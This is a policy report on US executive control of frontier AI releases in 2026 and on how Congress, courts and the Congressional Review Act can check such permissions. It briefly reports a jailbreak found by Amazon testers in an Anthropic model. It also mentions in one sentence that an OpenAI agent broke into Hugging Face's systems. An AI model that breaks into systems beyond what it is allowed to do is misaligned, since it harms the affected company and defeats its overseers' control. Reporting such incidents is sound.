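# How Congress, Courts and Independent Boards Can Check Executive Permissions for Frontier AI

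## Permissions, exemptions and where the executive's power comes from

In the United States, officials in the executive branch (the president and the departments and agencies under the president) decide which advanced AI models and computer chips companies may release, sell or share, and who is exempt from a restriction. A permission is any decision by these officials that lets a named AI model, chip or user go ahead where a restriction would otherwise apply. Permissions matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of their time. Congress, the courts and independent boards can each check a permission in some circumstances. How far they can do so depends largely on the law under which the officials acted and the form of the decision.

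### Delegation

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. Congress cannot pass a separate law for every shipment of chips, so it passes statutes that set a purpose and some limits, and leaves the individual decisions to an agency. Lawyers call this delegation. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), for example, Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need a license for which destinations, and which applicants receive one. Courts enforce limits on how much power Congress may delegate.

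A power to restrict usually carries a power to exempt. Some statutes grant that power explicitly. Under others it is implied, because officials who may choose what to restrict may also leave something out or remove it later. There is a strong practical case for exemptions, since general restrictions catch cases their drafters didn't foresee, such as a hospital that needs a restricted model to find security holes in its own network. But the power also lets officials decide, company by company, whom a restriction hurts.

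### Licenses, exemptions, voluntary clearance and procurement bans

A license permits a specific transaction that would otherwise be illegal. BIS has required one for exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The exporter applies, and BIS may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

An exemption, which officials also call a waiver or an exclusion, is a decision that a general restriction does not apply to a particular company, product or user. A licensed company remains under the restriction and must follow the license's terms, whereas an exempt company is free of the restriction. On June 26, 2026, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from a license requirement that the department had placed two weeks earlier on Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced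 AI Models*, 2026). A trusted partner is an organization that the government allows to use a model before, or despite, a restriction on general release.

Voluntary clearance is a government review that no law requires a company to undergo. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design one. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their abilities in cyberattack and defense. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration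 had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea.

This may not be voluntary in practice. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government can impose export controls on a company that does not cooperate. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Mayer Brown also notes that on June 26 another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such arrangements leave little to contest, because the company has made no application and so has no refusal to appeal, and its competitors may never learn the terms. The White House used the same approach in September 2026, when it signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

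A procurement ban restricts what the government buys. Its main instrument is the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Officials use it to keep the supplier's products out of government systems and contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes how the Defense Department designated Anthropic after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The corresponding permission is access to government work. By May 1, 2026, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. In principle, private customers can still use a banned supplier's products, although some defense contractors reportedly stopped using Anthropic's models.

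### The main legal sources of power

Officials need a legal basis for each of these decisions, and an executive order cannot create one where neither the Constitution nor Congress has supplied it. Four bodies of law matter most for AI models and chips:

- ECRA, together with the Export Administration Regulations that BIS issues, reaches goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses when they leave the country, move between foreign countries, or pass to foreign nationals inside the United States.
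- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 reaches transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 reaches domestic industry: the president can require companies to put government contracts first, pay them to expand production, and demand information from them.
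- Procurement law reaches what the government buys, and two of its provisions, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, allow agencies to exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk.

Of these, ECRA has been applied to AI the most. BIS can use it without a public announcement by sending an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for a stated kind of export. It is settled that the statute covers chips, but not whether it covers models that customers use over the internet. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau took the position that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In June 2026, however, Commerce treated remote access to Anthropic's models as a controlled release. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote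 access, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that Congress thinks the authority is missing. The bill is only suggestive evidence of that, since legislators sometimes codify a power that an agency arguably already has. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal basis plausible and the facts unclear.

The export regulations under ECRA also generally exclude software that its owner has published without restrictions, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains. BIS therefore has much less authority over a program that anyone can download than over one that a company keeps on its own servers.

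The Defense Production Act grants broader powers than presidents have used. Title I lets the president allocate materials and facilities, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet licensing conditions. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the Institute thought such a use unlikely. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act's information power to make developers of the most capable models report on training, security and safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the stopgap funding bill of autumn 2026 extends it only to December 11, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

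None of these laws covers the release of a model by an American company to American customers. As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets up general licensing of AI models. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion based on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political weight. Congress has not given that authorization. As of mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the newer proposals, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,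 Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Their remark fits the events of June 2026, when Commerce restricted only foreign nationals' access to the two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. The export control therefore had the effect of a domestic ban, without a domestic licensing law.

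### Rules and orders

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, divides most agency decisions into rules and orders. A rule sets general policy for the future, while an order decides a particular case, such as one license application. The APA defines licenses to include permits, approvals and statutory exemptions, so a decision to exempt one company will often be an order. The distinction is not always clear, because the APA also allows rules that apply to a single named party.

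Suppose BIS requires developers to get a license before giving foreign nationals access to a model with strong hacking abilities, and then wants to relax the requirement.

The executive could create an exemption by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The rule would exempt any lab that verified its users' identities and whose model resisted a stated set of attempts to get around its safeguards. For example, Lab A passes and releases its model abroad. Lab B fails, sees from the text what it lacks, fixes the fault and passes a month later. Lab C thinks the test is badly designed and can say so in public, to Congress or to a court.

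BIS could instead tell Lab A alone, by letter, that the license requirement no longer applies to its model. Lab B may have identical safeguards, but it has no published standard to meet and may not know that the letter exists. If it finds out and asks for the same treatment, BIS can refuse or not answer. The letter is an order, and its terms depend entirely on how officials regard one company.

An individual letter is faster than a general test and can fit facts that the test would miss. It also avoids several checks that Congress designed for rules, most importantly the Congressional Review Act. Publishing a general test does not guarantee fairness, however, because officials can draft it so narrowly that only one lab can pass.

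Commerce used letters for both the restriction on Anthropic and the later exemption. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes is-informed letters as a fairly regular tool for chip exports to China, often followed by a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for models by publishing the technical thresholds that concern it in the export regulations' holding category for newly controlled items. In a June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), House members asked Commerce whether it had followed ECRA's interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass that process.

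### Votes, vetoes and the number 34

Congress can cancel a permission, or take back the power used to grant it, by passing a law. A bill becomes law when both houses pass it in the same form and the president signs it. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of the members voting in each house pass it again.

With every seat filled and every member voting, it takes 218 representatives and 51 senators to pass a bill. For most bills the Senate first needs 60 votes to end debate, though some statutes waive this for particular measures. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore block an override and preserve the president's decision. Those 34 senators could come from as few as 17 states.

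Suppose a president exempts a friendly lab from a restriction, and 60 percent of each house (261 representatives and 60 senators) votes to cancel the exemption. If the president vetoes the bill, the exemption stands, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even after Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, they will need many Republican votes to undo a decision that President Trump wants to keep.

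Congress can therefore delegate a power to the executive more easily than it can take it back. It can delegate with ordinary majorities and a willing president, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to recover the power if the president objects. For this reason, much of the design work on checks aims to make a permission expire, or not take effect, unless Congress or a board acts, so that the president's side has to find the votes.

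### Delay and favoritism

Any check on permissions has to deal with two dangers that pull against each other.

One drawback of procedural requirements is delay in an emergency. If a model turns out to help criminals break into power grids, officials may need to act within hours, but an agency that must publish a proposal and collect comments will take months. Mark and Scher see a mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and the pace of AI progress, and think ordinary procedure may be too burdensome even for a well-designed approval system. Delay can also do harm when the government is lifting a restriction. Cyberdefenders were using Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it, and the department took two weeks to let organizations that run critical infrastructure use it again.

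The other danger is that officials will give permissions to friends and withhold them from critics. A recent example of possible favoritism outside AI involves the Defense Production Act. In 2025 Republicans in Congress set aside $1 billion for use under the Act, but budget rules kept them from specifying in the statute how to use it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found that in the weeks before the midterm elections the administration announced several projects alongside Republican candidates in contested races, including $42 million for a gas pipeline that a New York congressman had championed. The timing does not prove that politics drove the choices, since the projects also fit the administration's stated energy policy. But because the law contains no criteria, outsiders have no standard by which to judge the choices.

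Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms a few months before Commerce restricted its models, which raised worries about retaliation. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. But researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives Commerce's finding of risk a factual basis. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Commerce did not publish its letter or its reasons, so outsiders could not test either account. Just Security suggested that the department issue public guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other companies' models had the same weakness.

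## How the executive controlled model releases in 2026

Before June 2026, an American company could release a new AI model without the government's agreement. By the end of that month, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to offer one model only to customers the government approved. Congress passed no law on the subject that month, and officials relied on export controls and private requests.

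### The canceled signing and the order of June 2

President Trump came back to office promising to remove restrictions on AI developers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, traces his change of course to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had hacking abilities strong enough to be dangerous. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. White House staff briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans.

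The draft order that followed was mild. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and could give officials and trusted partners access 90 days before release to find and patch security holes. Most of the text dealt with the government's own defenses. The Commerce Department, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already signed agreements with the leading labs to test models before release, and the order would have extended those agreements.

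On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to the signing of an executive order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had called the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026), Sacks told him that some in the industry worried a "voluntary" review could turn into de facto licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

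Trump's coalition was split. A faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. Because an executive order needs only the president's signature, one call was enough to stop it. Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409.

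The most visible change was to the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump's final order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce the classified cyber test and the voluntary framework. The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director and other officials when deciding which models the review covers. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

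Two clauses near the end of the order limit how far a company can rely on its promises. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order if it thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model, and neither can a business that officials leave off a list of trusted partners. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) applies only to section 3 and did not limit the Commerce Department's export powers, which the department used ten days later.

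### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for general use, on June 9. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that officials did not object. According to Anthropic, the US government and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute both helped test the safeguards before launch.

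Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 that week (Herrera and Nolan 2026, *Fortune*) and found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon reported the jailbreak to administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

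Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In an X post summarized by Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reported that another official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" and said it had damaged the government's trust. A White House official denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

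In Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter also lacked specifics, and that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

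Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter, and cited an earlier case involving a global telecom company in which Anthropic revoked access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

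The two accounts agree on much of this. In both, the two sides talked before the letter went out, and Anthropic had not withdrawn the models by then. The 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, so Commerce allowed more time than the caller had threatened. The main disagreement is over whether the jailbreak was serious. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. However, she got the report from Anthropic, and the government published no evidence to compare with her judgment.

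### What the letter required

Secretary Lutnick signed the is-informed letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for this requirement. A section of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a provision of the export regulations covers cases where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick stressed that risk in the letter.

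Lutnick described a risk from a handful of foreign intelligence services, but the restriction also covered citizens of allied countries and people living in the United States. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. Lawyers also disagree about whether giving someone remote access to a model is an export.

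The legal ground also differed from officials' public explanation, which was a jailbreak that Anthropic could repair. Repairing it would not necessarily remove the risk that a foreign intelligence service would get hold of the model, so the letter gave Anthropic no clear way to get the model released.

American customers lost access because the letter restricted users by nationality rather than location. It covered foreign nationals inside the country, including many Anthropic employees, and the company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5, which Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The company warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

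According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the public learned of the restriction from Anthropic and press reports, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### Exemptions for listed partners, then withdrawal

Lutnick's second letter, sent on June 26, removed the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations named in its Annex A, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the controls still applied to every organization the administration had not approved. Fable 5 also remained under the controls.

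A list of named organizations suits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected organizations that could be vetted one at a time, while it had offered Fable 5 to the public. But a hospital group left out of Annex A would be unable to give Mythos 5 to a security engineer with a foreign passport, even if it had the same protections as a listed group that could. Commerce had published no criteria that the unlisted group could use to show it belonged on the list.

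Lutnick justified the exemption by saying that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for the partners (Reddie, 2026, in *Tech Policy Press*). He also wrote in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter exempted only some users of one existing model, but this commitment applied to Anthropic's models in general. Semafor saw this as the start of a new regime of government control over frontier releases.

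On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The law firm Spencer Fane aptly titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), because the withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce had the power to send the letter and does not prevent Commerce from sending another.

### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

While the Anthropic restriction was still in force, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the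 model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The government would approve access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

OpenAI launched the model on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording suggests that OpenAI chose the partners and told officials who they were, but press reports say the government approved them. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published enough to show which account is correct, so it is unclear who turned a customer away.

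Altman made clear the company would have preferred a normal launch. He called the limited preview "bad news" in a public post, and a memo to employees obtained by The Information described the arrangement as "not our preferred long term model". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

Officials gave OpenAI no license, and no public document records a legally binding order to the company. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that the administration was not becoming more heavy-handed. Axios also reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, which is evidence against the view that OpenAI cooperated only out of fear. However, the request to limit the launch became public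 only after officials had shown what they could do to a competitor.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The June order set a deadline at the start of August for the voluntary framework, and on August 3 a White House official said the agencies had met it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the test of cyber abilities and the threshold for coverage, which is reasonable because a published test could guide attackers or help developers tune a model to stay below the threshold. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said the White House was not going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

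Staff went through the framework with selected companies the next day. Uninvited companies did not learn its contents, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, and a month later they were relying largely on memory.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they described these terms:

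- The framework covers closed models, which their developers keep under their own control, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During a review of up to 30 days, the terms limit employees' access to the model and require a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it.
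- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than one office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form instead of early versions.

In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the framework's definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. That omission drew attention because an OpenAI agent had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

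Keeping the framework's text private favors companies that have already seen it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that smaller labs and others complained that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right called for publication, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The immediate damage may be smaller than these complaints imply, since people briefed on the framework expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. The secrecy mainly hurts companies nearing the frontier, which have to plan launches without knowing whether a month-long review applies or how to request one.

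The White House also has not shown that the government can keep up with model releases. Writing about the earlier draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough staff to handle every model in the queue. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that companies had recently released six models within three months.

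The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops a company from sharing a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to allies such as the United Kingdom, whose testers examined Fable 5 before its release.

### Releases from September to December

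The main delays companies announced in the autumn were their own decisions. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" level of cyber ability in its internal safety policy. At that level, a model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra in early September to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

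On November 30, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Astra, like GPT-5.6, went to a few organizations first and then to everyone else. The public learned that the government had asked for the limit on GPT-5.6 when the press obtained Altman's memo and OpenAI confirmed the request. If officials made a similar request under the framework and the company kept quiet, outsiders would see only a delayed release.

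### Who decided, and on what standard

The decisions of the summer differed in almost every respect that matters to a company hoping to predict or challenge the next one.

| Decision | Who decided | Stated standard | What became public | Ways to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Lutnick, after White House talks with Anthropic | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Anthropic's statement the same day; the leaked letter on June 16 | Talks with Commerce or a license application; one customer sued |
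| Mythos 5 exemption, June 26 | Lutnick | "Appropriate safeguards" at listed partners | Passages of the letter, through the press | No published procedure for organizations left off the list |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26, and clearance, July 8 | Two White House offices, with Lutnick involved | "Mythos-like" ability, according to an unnamed source | OpenAI's announcement and press reports | No formal order to appeal |
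| Coverage under the August framework | The NSA director | A classified threshold for cyber ability | Accounts from people briefed on it | No enforceable right under the order |

The day after the Anthropic restriction, an administration official gave Axios the closest thing to a general standard. The official said other companies' models did not pose a national security threat because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Within two weeks, OpenAI learned that this applied to GPT-5.6. But developers cannot tell in advance whether a model is at "Mythos level" unless the government shares its classified test.

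### The "de facto licensing" dispute

The day after the June 12 decision, a person familiar with it called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not cross the White House again. The Center for American Progress uses the same phrase and argues that the steps together created such a regime, though no single step did. Officials now decide whether a model is safe enough, who may have it early, and when the public may have it. The Anthropic letter serves as a warning to any company that goes ahead regardless. On this view, section 3(c) of the order is irrelevant because the threat comes from a different law.

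The think tank gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or it could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders could not tell because the rules and the list are both secret.

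Similar worries came from the right. Sacks had relayed the fear of de facto licensing to Trump in May, although by mid-June he was defending the restriction on Anthropic. Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized the White House for keeping its testing framework from the public. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had described government access through back channels, on terms set case by case, as "opaque and essentially lawless". He favors a review period before release, so his objection is to the lack of settled rules.

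The administration replies that the program is voluntary and the danger is real. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft more fully in May, arguing that it was about as modest as a federal intervention could be. They accepted that officials could pick winners and losers if they helped choose trusted partners, and that a voluntary program could become the template for a mandatory one. They thought the cyber threat justified those risks. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure after the first serious scare and would probably overreach.

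Much of that warning came true less than three weeks later. Trump had signed the order by June 12, but the agencies had until August to write the framework, so officials who took Amazon's report seriously had no agreed procedure to follow. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a secret decision by an administration with a record of punishing critics.

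The order is voluntary by its terms, but the June 12 letter was binding on Anthropic. The GPT-5.6 request falls between them, and whether it was voluntary depends on the consequences of refusing. Anthropic is the only company known to have resisted such a request, if officials' account of that Friday is right, and it lost both models the same night. One case involving a company already at odds with the government is weak evidence of a general policy, but other developers have no other known case to consider when an official makes a request.

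Several critics of the process want the government to have the power to restrict models. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

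## The Congressional Review Act and why it misses most exemptions

Congress can already cancel an agency rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 (CRA). This takes only simple majority votes, with no need for 60 votes in the Senate, though the president can veto the cancellation. *The Return of the Congressional Review Act* (Larkin 2024) explains that Congress designed the Act to come as close as the Constitution allows to the legislative veto, an older device for cancelling executive actions without the president's signature.

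The Act applies only to rules. Commerce imposed and relaxed its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models by letter, and the White House limited the launch of GPT-5.6 through a request to OpenAI, so the Act almost certainly did not apply to any of those decisions.

### From submission to signature

An agency must send each new rule to the House, the Senate and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, before the rule can take effect. Major rules, usually those that cost the economy $100 million or more a year, must also wait 60 days unless the agency claims an exception such as good cause. Agencies often miscalculate or ignore the wait. GAO (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued under President Biden had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day wait.

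The Congressional Research Service describes the rest of the procedure in *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026):

1. A member of either house introduces a joint resolution of disapproval, a measure that cancels the rule, within 60 days after Congress receives the rule and the Federal Register publishes it. The count includes weekends and holidays but skips long recesses.
2. The Act fixes the resolution's wording in a single sentence. Congress can reject the whole rule but cannot amend it or attach conditions.
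3. If a Senate committee has not acted 20 days after the submission, 30 senators can sign a petition that takes the resolution away from the committee.
4. Any senator can then call for an immediate vote on taking up the resolution. If a majority agrees, the Senate debates for at most ten hours and votes, with no amendments and no filibuster. The Senate has 60 of its own session days to do this.
5. The House has no fast track. Its leaders bring up the resolution if they want it to pass, and otherwise supporters need a majority of the House to sign a petition.
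6. The president signs or vetoes the resolution.

A cancelled rule loses its force immediately, and the law treats it as if it had never taken effect. If Congress cancelled an exemption, the restriction would apply again, and in principle it would have applied all along to companies that had relied on the exemption. The agency also may not issue a "substantially the same" rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The Act does not define that phrase. Critics have called a few agencies' replacement rules copies, but each agency argued that its new rule was different enough. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit recently interpreted this ban narrowly.

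If Congress ends its annual session before the 60 days are up, both periods start over on the fifteenth day of the next session. Congress calls this the lookback. According to the Congressional Research Service, it works the same way between the two sessions of one Congress as between one Congress and the next. It matters most when the presidency changes parties, because a new president and a friendly Congress can then cancel rules the previous administration issued in its last months.

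The Act also bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts that have examined the clause, including several federal appeals courts, conclude that it prevents them from striking down a rule on the ground that the agency failed to submit it to Congress. A few trial courts read the clause as barring review only of what Congress does. Under the majority reading, a lab that loses business to a competitor with an unsubmitted exemption cannot get a court to declare that the exemption never took effect. Larkin thinks the majority is wrong and wants Congress to let courts rule on failures to submit.

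### Forty-three cancelled rules

As of October 1, 2026, Congress had used the Act to cancel 43 rules, in four bursts.

| Congress | Rules cancelled | Signed by | Issued under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Trump | Obama, except one from 2017 |
| 2021–2022 | 3 | Biden | Trump |
| 2025–2026 | 23 | Trump | Biden |

The exception was a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in Trump's first year, while an Obama appointee still ran the bureau. No president has signed a resolution against a rule issued by an agency head he had appointed.

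The White House reviews most important rules before agencies issue them, so a president who dislikes a rule can stop it or have the agency withdraw it. The American Action Forum (2025), a center-right think tank that tracks resolutions under the Act, concludes that they typically succeed only when the White House changes parties and the new president's party also controls both houses. Presidents have usually vetoed resolutions against their own policies. They vetoed 17 between 1996 and 2025: five by Obama, one by Trump in his first term and 11 by Biden, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

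Administrations can time their rules to avoid the lookback period. Biden's White House pushed its highest priorities through early in 2024, before the period opened that August. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* counts more than 100 major rules that the White House reviewed and agencies released during the lookback period without a court-ordered deadline. Congress cancelled two of them. The essay's lead author, Richard Revesz, ran that White House review and has an interest in showing that it worked, but Congress did not use the Act to cancel the most prominent climate rules.

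### Letters and named companies

The Act uses the APA's broad definition of a rule but excludes some categories, including rules of particular applicability, which are aimed at specific parties. It also does not cover orders or actions by the president.

GAO treats a rule as particular when an agency addresses it to an identified party and uses it to govern what that party may do, given that party's circumstances. Lutnick's June 12 letter fits that description whether lawyers call it an order or a very narrow rule. His June 26 letter is a slightly less clear case because it benefited every organization in Annex A, but it named each of them. Executive Order 14409 is outside the Act because Trump issued it himself.

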